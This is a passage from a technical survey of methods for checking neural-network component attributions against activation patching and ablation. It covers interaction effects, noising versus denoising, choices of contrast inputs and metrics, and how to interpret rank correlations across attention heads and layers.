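The fitted weights predict joint ablations best because they include a positive weight for the backup, B, which matters in the 12 cases where A or E is missing. But they predict that removing B alone would lower the score by 1.5, when it changes nothing, and that removing A and B together would lower it by 2.5, when the true drop is 3. An additive model can therefore predict most ablations well and still misrank a component by the effect of removing it alone.

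Random ablations are also easier to predict than the deliberate ones researchers tend to care about, such as removing all the name movers together with their backups. If each test removes a random 5% of the components, it removes both a component and its only backup in about one case in 400, so additive scores could be completely wrong about that pair with almost no loss of accuracy. COAR's results show only that additive scores predict new ablations of the same random kind.

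*Matryoshka attribution* also learns from joint interventions, but it only learns an order in which to keep components and doesn't predict the score. All component scores start equal. At each training step, the method picks a random number k and uses the current component scores to divide a total weight of k among the components. It then mixes each component's normal activation with its activation on a contrast prompt, according to the component's weight, and adjusts the component scores so that the model better keeps its original answer. Because k varies, the final order has to work for both small and large circuits.

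On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, this method scored 5.6, while the next entry scored 1.95. Circuits that matched the full model's logit difference at every size would score about 1. A score of 5.6 means the selected circuits favour the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out components that oppose it. The paper notes this problem and adds a measure that rewards small circuits for getting the answer right. On that measure, the method's standard version either beat integrated gradients or came close behind, depending on the type of component.

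Joint interventions ranked attention heads and whole MLP layers in close to the same order as patching them one at a time. Weak gradient methods agreed with both rankings for attention heads but not for MLP layers. So single and joint interventions can rank large components similarly.

### Effects of joint interventions

Even a perfect correction for each component wouldn't predict what happens when several change together. To second order, patching components i and j together adds an interaction term to their separate effects:

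joint effect ≈ effect of i + effect of j + δᵢᵀHᵢⱼδⱼ

where Hᵢⱼ describes how the gradient for i changes as j changes. In the product example, the separate effects are −6 and −6 and the interaction is (−2) × 1 × (−3) = 6, which gives the correct joint effect of −6. Zhang and Wang leave these terms out because measuring all of them would take a number of calculations that grows with the square of the number of components. For the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B, there are 523,776 pairs.

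The pairwise term can't reveal a dormant backup like B either, because B doesn't respond to small changes in A. A five-step correction for A would capture B's response, since it follows the patch past the point where B switches on, but B's own score would remain zero. More generally, Zhang and colleagues note that low error on individual effects with their method doesn't imply that a circuit will behave faithfully when one intervenes on all of it.

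More accurate estimates can still help in choosing a circuit. On the benchmark, Zhang and Wang's five-step correction did better than plain gradient estimates and EAP-IG on both measures in five of the six settings they tested. But the separate edge-patching results show that exact single effects aren't always the best guide. One forward pass with a whole set of components patched measures their joint effect, so there is no need to estimate it, but it is hard to know which of the many possible sets to try.

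## Is patching a stable standard to compare against?

Every comparison above uses the measured effect as the standard for judging the linear score. A component's effect can be measured in several ways, and these can rank the same components differently. A linear score can agree with one measurement and disagree with another, so a low correlation may come from the choice of experiment rather than a fault in the score.

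### AND gates and OR gates

Noising and denoising give opposite results on two simple circuits. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine components A and B that feed a third component, C, and only C writes to the output. A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the contrast run. In one circuit C is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, and in the other it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1.

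| Circuit | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | C falls from 1 to 0 | C stays at 0 |
| C = A OR B | C stays at 1 | C rises from 0 to 1 |

B behaves in the same way. Each input to the AND gate is necessary but not sufficient for the output, while each input to the OR gate is sufficient but not necessary. A researcher who only noises will therefore miss the OR gate's inputs, and one who only denoises will miss the AND gate's.

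Gradient estimates depend on the direction too. The AND gate computes A × B and the OR gate computes A + B − A × B. In the clean run, the slope for A is 1 in the AND gate and 0 in the OR gate. In the contrast run, these slopes are 0 and 1. The clean-run gradient therefore predicts noising exactly and the contrast-run gradient predicts denoising exactly, but each is wrong for both gates in the other direction. The direct contributions of A and B are zero in both runs, which matches denoising for the AND gate and noising for the OR gate.

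Denoising also tends to favour late components. In another of Heimersheim and Nanda's examples, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron raises the logit of "Prize" when both words are present. If the contrast prompt consists of random words, noising shows that both the head and the neuron are necessary. Denoising identifies only the neuron, because the neuron's clean activation already reflects the head's output, whereas restoring the head alone leaves the second word wrong. Direct contributions also identify only the neuron, so in this circuit they would agree with denoising but not with noising. Nadaf compared direct contributions only with noising.

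Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, looked for such gates in GPT-2 Small. They added a third type, the ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately, so both noising and denoising detect them. On the name task, they used each method to find a circuit of about the same size, then labelled connections AND if only noising found them, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. To check the labels, they removed one or two connections into the same component. Removing a second AND connection did little further damage, removing a single OR connection did little damage, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

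With ACDC's one-by-one search, the three gate types were about equally common, so about half of the connections in each circuit must have been missing from the other. Some of these missing connections may have had effects close to the cut-off. ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two types, so noising and denoising may give more similar results for the largest effects.

The search order also affects which components appear important. When ACDC uses noising on an OR gate, it discards the first input it tests because the output doesn't change. It then keeps the second input because removing that one too would change the output. If it tested the inputs in the opposite order, it would keep the other one.

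### A layer that restores the answer but is hardly missed

Patching and ablation gave very different results in a small 2026 experiment on Qwen1.5-1.8B, an open language model. The prompt named four fruits and then repeated three of them, and the model had to supply the fourth. The answer was "Mango" on the clean prompt and "Orange" on the contrast prompt. The logit difference, "Mango" minus "Orange", was 9.35 in the clean run and −10.72 in the contrast run. Patching the clean output of layer 12's attention sublayer into the contrast run restored 79.9% of the gap between the two runs, enough to change the answer to "Mango". But ablating the same sublayer in the clean run left 92.6% of that run's logit difference.

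Much of the difference between the two results could come from the baseline, though other components may also back up the sublayer in the clean run. Ablation replaced the clean output with zeros, while patching replaced the contrast run's output, which strongly favoured the other answer. Ablating the sublayer in the contrast run moved the margin from −10.72 to 0.08. By this measure, the sublayer added 10.8 in favour of "Orange" in that run, but only about 0.7 in favour of "Mango" in the clean run. If these effects simply added up, swapping one output for the other would shift the margin by 11.5, or 57% of the gap, without any backup from other components.

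Two heads in the same layer behaved roughly like inputs to an AND gate. Patching either one alone closed 17.2% of the gap, while patching both closed 74.8%. These figures come from one pair of prompts, so they show that the measurements can diverge but not how often they do.

### Contrast inputs

The choice of contrast input can determine which components appear important at all. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested this on GPT-2 Small's name task, where the right answer is "Mary". They patched clean attention heads into contrast runs and counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. These results use the logit difference:

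| Change that makes the contrast prompt | Name movers detected | S-inhibition heads detected |
|---|---|---|
| The second "John" becomes "Mary" | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 |
| The first mentions of both names become unrelated names | 3 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

Both contrasts are reasonable, but they trace different information. Zhang and Nanda suggest that the first traces which name is the answer or where it appears, while the second traces the names themselves. Name movers score highly on direct contribution, so direct contributions would probably correlate better with the effects from the second contrast.

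Another way to make a contrast run is to add random noise to the embeddings of the important words. On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, this produced a clear peak in the effects of MLP layers around layer 16. When Zhang and Nanda instead replaced the subject with a similar one, such as the Colosseum in place of the Eiffel Tower, the peak was two to five times lower. On addition and subtraction in the larger GPT-J, however, replacing the numbers gave a sharper peak than adding noise did.

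Noise may disrupt the model more generally as well as remove the relevant fact. In clean runs of the name task, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the right name. After a name replacement, they kept the same pattern with the names' roles reversed, but after noise they put 0.26 on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads' clean values fully recovered the answer after a name replacement, but only about half of the logit difference after noise. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend replacing words where possible.

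### Metrics

Changing only the metric can reverse the sign of an effect. When Zhang and Nanda patched GPT-2 Small's heads into runs with noise on a date-range task, head 6.1 had a clear negative effect on the logit difference but a clear positive effect on the probability of a correct year.

Measuring effects by probability can also miss components that work against the right answer. On the name task, changing the second "John" to "Mary" reduced the average probability of the original answer to 0.03, so patching a head could lower it by at most another 0.03. The threshold for detecting a negative effect was about −0.027, so one of the two negative name movers, with an effect of −0.022, was missed. The logit difference detected both.

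On a single prompt with only two possible answers, probability and logit difference would rank signed effects in the same order, because a higher logit difference always means a higher probability. The order can change once researchers average over prompts. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, raising a logit by 2 can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts. Averages of probabilities therefore give more weight to prompts on which the model is undecided. Probability also changes when a component promotes names in general, even though this leaves the difference between two names' logits unchanged.

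Heimersheim and Nanda still prefer the logit difference, but it can mislead in denoising experiments. A contrast run usually favours the wrong answer strongly, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower the wrong answer's logit and appear to restore the right answer. Looking at the two logits separately can reveal this.

### Two implementations of the same ablation

Even when researchers agree on the experiment, the software may run a different one. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited existing code for ablating attention heads. In GPT-2 Small, the attention sublayer joins the 64-number outputs of 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers, then multiplies this list by an output matrix that mixes the heads. The code zeroed a block of 64 numbers after this mixing, so it removed part of every head's output instead of all of one head's.

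Suppose two heads produce 1 and 2, and the output matrix turns these into their sum, 3, and their difference, −1. Removing the first head means setting its output to zero before the matrix is applied, which leaves 2 and −2. Setting the sum to zero afterward leaves 0 and −1, which doesn't correspond to removing either head.

Huang compared this method with a corrected version that sets the 64 numbers to zero before the mixing. The model had to repeat a sequence of four random words, and Huang measured how much the log-probability of the last word fell. Across all 144 heads, the Spearman correlation between the two methods' effects was 0.110. Their lists of the five most important heads had none in common, which would happen 84% of the time with random lists. The effects were also almost unrelated in DistilGPT2, a smaller model, where the Pearson correlation was 0.001.

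The first method has a bug, so the 0.110 doesn't measure disagreement between valid standards. The corrected ranking was very stable, with a Spearman correlation of 0.974 between two separate halves of the data. But a researcher who compared an accurate linear score with the faulty ablation would probably have found almost no correlation and might have blamed the score. Huang's code tests for this error by checking that the ablation changes only the intended head's numbers before the mixing.

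Huang also shows why accuracy is a poor measure for ranking heads. GPT-2 Small got none of the arithmetic questions right, so no ablation could lower its accuracy. It got 99.5% of the copying questions right, so ablating a head could make the model much less confident without changing an answer. In both cases, many heads would tie on accuracy even if their effects on log-probability differed.

### Patches that take a network outside its normal range

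An intervention can also change the output through a route that the network doesn't normally use. This problem is easiest to see in subspace patching, which replaces only an activation's projection onto a chosen direction v:

patched activation = a + (v·a′ − v·a) v

Here v has length 1, a is the original activation and a′ is the activation from the other run. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024) showed that patching along a direction can have the intended effect even if the model doesn't use that direction in the way the result suggests.

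In their simplest example, a network with input x has three hidden units with the values x, 0 and x. It multiplies them by 0, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so the output is x. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third passes the input's value to the output.

Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction that combines the first two units equally, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 4 + 1 = 5, as if this direction carried the input. But replacing the first two units with their full values from the input-5 run, separately or together, leaves the output at 1.

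Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. They trained a direction in the activations of one MLP layer to represent the order of the two names. Patching along it reduced the logit difference by 46.7% on average. When they removed the part of the direction that the MLP's output matrix maps to zero, the reduction was only 13.5%, and patching the whole MLP activation increased the logit difference by 8%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, enough to reverse the model's preference on average, and by 127.5% after the same kind of removal.

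In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the term "illusion" and regard these results as facts about how networks represent information. They applied the removal test to the third unit in the simple example, which both sides agree carries the signal, and only 20% of its effect remained. The test therefore rejects a correct answer, so it can't reliably identify wrong ones.

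Their calculation leaves the shortened direction at its reduced length. By the same calculation, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the genuine one does. If one rescales the shortened directions to length 1, both keep 100%. Either way, the test fails to single out the misleading direction, which supports Wu and colleagues' objection, at least for this network.

They also point out that patching the MLP direction in GPT-2 Small changed the preferred name on only 4.2% of prompts, which they regard as a failure to find anything. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't explain why patching the direction had a larger effect than patching the whole MLP. That result doesn't depend on the removal test, and it suggests the direction's effect wasn't part of the MLP's normal role in the task.

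Researchers who rank heads or layers usually patch whole activations, which avoids this problem. But the patched activation still joins a residual stream from a different run, and the network may never produce that combination on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) proves a related result for patching individual neurons. Suppose two neurons' joint activations always stay within a distance of 1 from some centre. One normal activation lies 1 to the right of the centre and another 1 above it. Combining the first's horizontal coordinate with the second's vertical coordinate gives a point about 1.41 from the centre, outside the normal range. Enough patches will eventually produce a point outside the normal range unless the normal activations fill a box aligned with the neurons' axes.

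Leaving the normal range is harmless for many purposes if it makes no difference to later layers. But it can activate parts of the network that are normally inactive. Grant and colleagues built a small network that puts an input in class A if any of its three hidden units is active. Inputs from class A activate the first or second unit, inputs from class B activate none, and the third is always inactive. They then added the average difference between the two classes to the activations for class B. The network then classified both class B inputs as A, as intended, but for one of them only the third unit was active.

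For that input, all three units are inactive before the change, so the gradient is zero and a gradient estimate would predict no effect, which is wrong by the usual standard. But the measured effect comes entirely from a unit that the network never uses on normal inputs, so the estimate describes the network's normal behaviour better than the intervention does.

Grant and colleagues also tested a partial remedy for methods that learn which subspace to patch. They added a training term that pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the same intended meaning. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small weight on this term brought the patched activations closer to normal ones without making the interventions less accurate. They warn that the term only lowers the risk of activating silent parts of the network. The remedy also doesn't apply directly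 to ordinary patching of heads and layers, which doesn't learn a subspace.

### Effects that aren't specific to the task

A component can have a large measured effect on a task because it matters for almost everything the model does. Intervening on the five heads that Huang selected by corrected ablation reduced the log-probability on new copying examples by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads. But Huang found no reliable evidence that, relative to random heads, the selected heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The evidence was suggestive in the first run (p = 0.078) and weaker in a larger one (p = 0.274).

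Li and Subramani found the same problem in circuits for six tasks. For each example, they selected the 10% of components with the highest gradient-based scores. They defined a task's circuit as the components selected in at least half of its examples. To test whether a circuit was specific to its task, they compared the damage to the task from ablating that circuit with the average damage from ablating the other tasks' circuits.

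| Circuits found with EAP-IG | Share of a typical example's circuit that the task circuit covers | Extra loss of accuracy from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 88.6% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Individual MLP neurons | 3.9% | 29.4 percentage points |

Circuits of attention heads and MLP layers were consistent from example to example but hardly specific to a task. Neuron circuits were task-specific but varied between examples. RelP produced broadly the same pattern. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP layers.

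A high correlation between a linear score and ablation could therefore mean that both identify components with general functions. To check this, one can measure the same components' effects on an unrelated task, subtract them, and see whether the correlation remains. A separate problem with neurons is that the important ones may change from prompt to prompt. An average ranking may then describe few individual prompts well, even if the score and the intervention agree on that ranking.

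### What to fix before comparing

A fair comparison needs the same choices on both sides, and these differ between direct contributions and gradient estimates.

| Choice | Testing direct contributions | Testing gradient estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Positions | Intervene only where the model gives its answer | Use the same positions for the patch and the estimate |
| Contrast input | Match the information that the score should trace, and align the answer positions | Use the same pair of inputs for both, aligned token by token |
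| Direction | Report noising and denoising separately | Take the gradient from the run that receives the patch |
| Metric | Use a logit difference or another score that is linear in the final vector, apart from normalisation | Use the same smooth score for both, and avoid starting at its minimum |
| Baseline | Compare zero ablation with the contribution, and patching with the difference between two contributions | Use the same replacement activation for both |

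Researchers should choose the contrast input, direction and metric before they see any correlations. Two contrast inputs, two directions and three metrics allow twelve comparisons, and reporting only the highest correlation would make a linear score look more reliable than it is. If they have no reason to prefer one combination, reporting all twelve is better.

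## How should a rank correlation across components be read?

A comparison between a linear score and a measured effect usually produces a single number, but very different patterns of agreement can give the same number. With a Spearman correlation of 0.3, the score might predict the effect poorly across all components, or almost perfectly for the important ones and no better than chance for the rest.

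### Components that do almost nothing

Jantsch and colleagues checked their target propagation scores against exact activation patching for all 1,024 attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B, using 200 examples of the name task.

| Measure of agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Spearman correlation over all heads | 0.39 |
| Spearman correlation over heads with a clear effect | 0.905 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.80 |
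| Overlap between the two top-20 lists | 70% |

They attribute the low overall figure to about 900 heads with negligible effects, whose order can change with very little noise. A simple calculation supports this. Suppose both methods put the other 124 heads first, in exactly the same order, and put the 900 negligible heads in unrelated orders. If q is the share of negligible components, then

ρ ≈ 1 − q³

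Here q is 900/1,024, so ρ is 0.32. A score with no errors on the important heads would therefore do slightly worse than target propagation did. Shuffling the 124 important heads among themselves would lower the overall correlation only from 0.321 to 0.319.

If only half of the heads were negligible, the same flawless score would reach a Spearman correlation of 0.88. Spearman correlations are therefore hard to compare between studies with different shares of negligible components. Negligible components can also raise a poor correlation, as B did in the four-component example.

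Researchers who compare explanations of a model's inputs ran into this problem earlier. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (Jukić, Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which two methods score the words of "The old Japanese movie Rashomon is great". Both give "great" by far the highest score but rank the other six words, which all score 0.06 or less, in opposite orders. Kendall's τ is −0.43 because 15 of the 21 word pairs are reversed. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (Neely, Schouten and colleagues, 2022) has a real example from a film review. Most of the methods tested highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average τ between methods was 0.01.

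Leaving out the idle components avoids this problem, but someone then has to decide which components to keep. Jantsch and colleagues' figure of 0.905 covers heads chosen by their measured effects, which excludes any head that the score ranked highly but patching showed to be useless. A researcher who relies on the score would want to know about such false alarms. Some of these errors do appear in the top-20 lists, where six of the score's top 20 heads were missing from patching's top 20.

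Dropping the heads in the middle also makes a signed ranking easier to predict. Suppose half of the remaining heads raise the model's score and half lower it. If a method gets every sign right, as Jantsch and colleagues report for these heads, the expected Spearman correlation is 0.75 even if the order within each half is random. The method then needs an average correlation of only about 0.62 within each half to reach 0.905.

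Choosing heads by the linear score matches what a researcher would do and includes heads with high scores but little effect. However, it leaves out important heads with low scores. Taking every head in either top-20 list biases the correlation downwards, because a head on only one list must rank high on one measure and lower on the other. It is best to report the correlation separately for heads chosen by the score and heads chosen by the measured effect.

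### Depth can reverse the sign

Because direct contributions tend to be larger in late layers and total effects in early ones, a correlation can be negative even if the score orders the components within each layer perfectly. Take a network with two components in each of three layers:

| Layer | Attribution | Rank | Measured effect | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1 | 6 | 9 | 2 |
| Early | 0.2 | 5 | 10 | 1 |
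| Middle | 0.5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Middle | 0.6 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Late | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Late | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

The squared rank differences add up to 64, so ρ = 1 − 384/210 = −0.83. But in every layer, the component with the larger attribution also has the larger effect.

One remedy is to compute the correlation separately in each layer and average the results, which gives 1 in the example. Another is to subtract each layer's average rank from the ranks of its components and correlate the remainders. In the example, these are +0.5 and −0.5 in every layer for both measures, so the correlation is again 1.

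A partial correlation does something similar using depth as a number. Write s for the attribution score, e for the measured effect and d for depth:

partial ρ = (ρ(s,e) − ρ(s,d) ρ(e,d)) / √((1 − ρ(s,d)²)(1 − ρ(e,d)²))

In the example, the correlation with depth is 0.956 for attribution and −0.956 for the measured effect, so the partial correlation is (−0.829 + 0.914)/(1 − 0.914) = 1. This formula removes only a steady trend with depth. If the effects peak in the middle of the network, as they did on one of Nadaf's pairs, subtracting layer averages works better.

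If a layer has only two components, the rank correlation within it must be +1 or −1, and the two rankings would match in all of three such layers by chance one time in eight. This problem arises when the components are whole sublayers, because each layer has just one attention sublayer and one MLP. Researchers can instead compute the correlation within groups of neighbouring layers. In Nadaf's models, groups of four layers would give eight groups of eight sublayers.

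Correcting for depth changes what the correlation measures. In the example, the uncorrected −0.83 correctly indicates that the attributions are a poor guide to the most important components across the whole network. The within-layer result is more useful to someone who has already chosen a layer. It also suggests a practical fix, patching a few components in each layer and using the results to rescale that layer's scores.

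A score can also predict ablation damage well across layers and badly within one. In *Borrowed Geometry*, Bektursun (2026) scored 192 attention heads in six layers of Gemma 4 31B by how strongly they attend to matching words in English text. Bektursun then trained small input and output layers around the frozen heads, so that the model could process strings of bits, and ablated each head. Five heads ranked first or second for damage on at least one of four tasks, and four of those five were among the top 38 for word matching. But among the 32 heads of layer 26, on a robot-control task, ablating heads with higher matching scores tended to do less damage (a Spearman correlation of −0.37). The matching score isn't an attribution. The two results also come from different tasks, so depth may not explain the contrast. Even so, a score's success at picking out a few important heads across several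 layers is weak evidence that it ranks heads correctly within one layer.

### Signs, outliers and averages

Ranking by absolute size can hide sign errors. Suppose four components contribute 4, 2, −1 and −3, and removing them lowers the score by −4, −2, 1 and 3. The Spearman correlation is 1 for absolute sizes and −1 for signed values. Absolute sizes are enough to decide which components to study, but an explanation must also correctly identify which components support the answer and which oppose it.

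Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, asked 25 data scientists when they consider two explanations to disagree. Nineteen mentioned differences in sign among the top features. All but one of the 25 said that importance values from different methods aren't directly comparable. This is a good reason to use ranks for a measure like the size of a weight gradient. It is a weaker reason for direct contributions and gradient estimates, which have the same units as patching effects, so researchers can also check whether those values are the right size.

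Pearson correlations do use the sizes, which is why Jukić and colleagues recommend them over rank correlations. In their example with "great", the Pearson correlation is 0.99 only because of that word, and leaving it out changes the correlation to −1.

Their experiments are also weaker evidence against Kendall's τ than they suggest. They found that Pearson correlations were consistently higher and concluded that τ penalises trivial differences too harshly. However, the two measures have different scales. For normally distributed scores,

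τ = (2/π) arcsin r

so a Pearson correlation of 0.45 corresponds to a τ of about 0.30. For one pair of methods on one dataset, Jukić and colleagues report 0.45 and 0.31, which is almost what the formula predicts. On film reviews, the same pair had 0.59 and 0.29, where the formula predicts 0.40, so trivial differences may have mattered more there. Neely and colleagues also tried Pearson and Spearman correlations and found results similar to those for τ, so the choice of coefficient probably doesn't explain most of the disagreement they found.

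*Ties Matter* (2023), which concerns automatic metrics for translation quality, recommends reporting both Pearson and Kendall when linear agreement and correct ranking both matter. A roughly linear score does well on Pearson even if it is noisy, and a perfectly ordered score does well on Kendall even if the relationship is curved. For components, recomputing the Pearson correlation without the largest component also helps. This would test Nadaf's explanation that single extreme components cause the gap between the Pearson and Spearman results for one ArmoRM pair.

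Researchers who use many prompts must also choose whether to average before or after ranking. Suppose component A has effects of 9, 0 and 0 on three prompts, while B has an effect of 2 on each. A ranks first by average effect (3 against 2), but B ranks first on two of the three prompts. Averaging first gives more weight to prompts with large effects, while ranking first weights all prompts equally. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) describes both options for regions of images. Researchers must also decide whether to take absolute values before averaging, since effects of 2 and −2 average to 0, while their absolute values average to 2.

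Averaging the correlations from separate prompts can give a much lower figure than correlating the averages. Suppose each component's score and effect share a stable part with a variance of 1, and each also varies independently from prompt to prompt with a variance of 3. The correlation on a single prompt is then 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. Averaging over 100 prompts reduces the variance of the independent parts to 0.03, which raises the correlation to 1/1.03, or 0.97. The 0.97 is the right figure for a claim about average importance, but it would be misleading as a
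 guide to explaining one output.

Krippendorff's alpha measures how much a ranking changes from one input to another:

α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

A coefficient of agreement measures how consistent a set of rankings is. It is 1 if the ranking is the same every time and 0 if it is random. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses such a coefficient to check whether an evaluation metric ranks attribution methods consistently across images. Calculating it for components ranked separately on each prompt would show how well an average ranking describes individual prompts.

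### Unreliable measurements lower the ceiling

Even a perfect score can't correlate perfectly with a noisy measurement. The psychologist Charles Spearman published a formula for this in 1904, now known as the correction for attenuation:

observed correlation ≈ true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the effect)

Reliability is the correlation between two independent repeats of the same measurement. If the score's reliability is 0.8 and the effect's is 0.5, the highest expected correlation between them is √(0.8 × 0.5), or about 0.63. A true correlation of 0.9 would then appear as about 0.57.

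Patching one component on one prompt gives the same result every time, so the noise comes mainly from the choice of prompts and replacement activations. To estimate it, a researcher can split the prompts randomly into two halves and calculate every component's average score and average effect in each. The correlation between the two halves' effects is the effect's reliability, and the correlation between their scores is the score's reliability. The researcher then correlates the scores from one half with the effects from the other. If that correlation is 0.5 and the reliabilities are as above, the corrected estimate is 0.5/0.63 = 0.79.

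Measuring the score and the effect on opposite halves of the prompts prevents an unusual prompt from shifting both in the same direction, which could make the formula overestimate the true correlation. The formula strictly applies only to Pearson correlations, so corrected rank correlations are approximate.

Using more prompts raises the limit that noise places on the correlation. Doubling the number of prompts changes a reliability of r to 2r/(1 + r), so 0.5 becomes 0.67. Noise hardly affects some results, such as Huang's corrected ablation ranking. With enough prompts, even the ranking of 900 heads that have almost no effect might become stable, but the differences between them would still be too small to be useful.

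Noise of this kind pulls correlations towards zero, so it can't by itself explain a clearly negative one. A study with one prompt pair per category, like Nadaf's comparison, gives no way to estimate how reliable its rankings are.

### Components are not independent samples

A standard p-value for a correlation across 64 sublayers treats them as 64 independent observations. But neighbouring sublayers often have similar scores and similar effects, so they provide less information than that. If a is the correlation between neighbours in the list of scores, b is the same for effects, and similarity fades steadily with distance, then

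effective number of components ≈ n (1 − ab) / (1 + ab)

If a and b are both 0.8, the 64 sublayers count as about 14 independent ones. A Spearman correlation across 64 independent components has a p-value below 0.05 if it is beyond about ±0.25, but across 14 it has to be beyond about ±0.54. None of Nadaf's six correlations is that strong. The 0.8 is only an illustration, but anyone with the data could calculate the real values. The robot-control correlations have a similar problem, because the same few layers appear under each kind of altered instruction.

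The 64 sublayers are all the sublayers in the model, not a sample from a larger set. Researchers usually want to know whether the agreement would hold on other prompts or in other models, and the p-value does not test this even after the number of components is corrected.

One can use the bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts. Given the stored score and effect of every component on every prompt, one draws a new set of prompts of the same size, allowing repeats, and recomputes the averages, the two rankings and their correlation. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the correlations gives an approximate confidence interval. This requires no further patching, and because it keeps all the components of a model together, dependence between them doesn't invalidate the interval. If several prompts come from the same template, one should draw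 whole templates instead of individual prompts.

One can test whether a score contains information beyond depth by shuffling the scores within each layer many times and counting how often the shuffled correlation is as strong as the real one. Shuffling within layers preserves the trend with depth, so that trend alone can't produce a significant result.

A result from one model has to be tested in others to show that it generalises. In Bektursun's first robot-control model, ablating a head with a high word-matching score reduced success 3.2 times as much as ablating a control head. Across five models trained from different random seeds, including the first, this ratio averaged 1.82. It was above 1 in every model, but ranged from 1.17 to the first model's 3.20. All five were trained on top of the same language model, so they can't show whether the finding holds for other language models. With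 so few models, reporting the correlation for each is more informative than giving only an average.

### Choosing a measure for the task

Spearman and Kendall correlations treat errors at the top and bottom of a ranking alike, but in most uses of a ranking these errors don't matter equally. Suppose ten components have measured effects of 10, 5, 3, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. One score ranks them correctly except that it swaps the first and fifth, and another swaps only the sixth and tenth. Both scores have the same Spearman correlation and the same Kendall correlation with the measured effects, even though the first score puts the component with the largest effect in fifth place.

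| Measure | First and fifth swapped | Sixth and tenth swapped | Most useful for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.81 | 0.81 | Comparing complete rankings |
| Kendall | 0.69 | 0.69 | Estimating how often the score orders a pair correctly |
| Weighted Kendall | 0.47 | 0.86 | Explanations that discuss components in order of importance |
| Rank-biased overlap | 0.65 | 0.97 | Comparing ranked shortlists that share only some components |
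| Overlap of the top three | 67% | 100% | Checking which components a shortlist includes |
| Effect captured by the top three | 50% | 100% | Screening, where missing a large effect is the main risk |

Kendall's τ is the easiest of these to interpret because, without ties, (1 + τ)/2 is the share of pairs that both rankings put in the same order. *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (2023) treats two evaluation metrics as potentially redundant only if τ is above 0.9, which means they agree on more than 95% of pairs.

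Weighted Kendall's τ weights each pair of components, here by 1/i + 1/j for ranks i and j, so mistakes near the top count more. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) favours such weights. It finds that weights that fall more slowly, with the logarithm of the rank, give results too close to the ordinary τ, while weights that fall with the square of the rank give results too far from it. *Weighting by Tying* (2023) lists several other weighted versions of Spearman's and Kendall's measures, so researchers should choose the weights before they see the results.

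Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, developed rank-biased overlap for lists such as search results, which may be incomplete or share only some items. At each depth d, one calculates A(d), the share of items that the two lists have in common among their first d. The overall measure is a weighted average:

rank-biased overlap = (1 − p) × [A(1) + p A(2) + p² A(3) + …]

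A lower p puts more weight on the top of the lists. The table uses p = 0.8, which corresponds to a reader who looks at five items on average. The result runs from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the lists share no items, rather than that their orders are unrelated, as it would for a correlation.

Top-k overlap is simple, but its meaning depends on k. Two random lists of the top 20 out of 1,024 heads share 2% of their members on average, so Jantsch and colleagues' 70% is far above chance. Krishna and colleagues compared the top five of seven features on one dataset, where any two lists must share at least three features and random lists share 71% of their features on average. Krishna and colleagues also define stricter versions that count a shared feature only if it has the same sign, the same rank, or both. Neely and colleagues point out that no systematic way exists to choose k across models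 and tasks, so it is safer to report overlap for a range of k values.

The captured effect takes account of how serious each mistake is:

captured effect = total measured effect of the score's top k / total measured effect of the true top k

If the 20th and 21st components have almost equal effects, swapping them lowers the top-20 overlap but barely changes this ratio. For screening, k can be larger than the number of important components, because patching can remove false positives later. A score that puts the ten most important heads in its top 100 is good enough for screening, even if it orders them badly.

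For pruning, the mistakes to worry about are at the bottom of the ranking. An engineer who plans to delete the lowest-ranked half of the components should check the largest measured effect in that half. In the ten-component example, swapping the first and fifth components would do no extra harm, because the bottom five would be the same as in the correct ranking. But if the most important component, now fifth, then changed places with the sixth, it would be deleted, even though the Spearman correlation would fall only from 0.81 to 0.75. The engineer also needs to test the pruned model, since the effects of individual components don't add up reliably.

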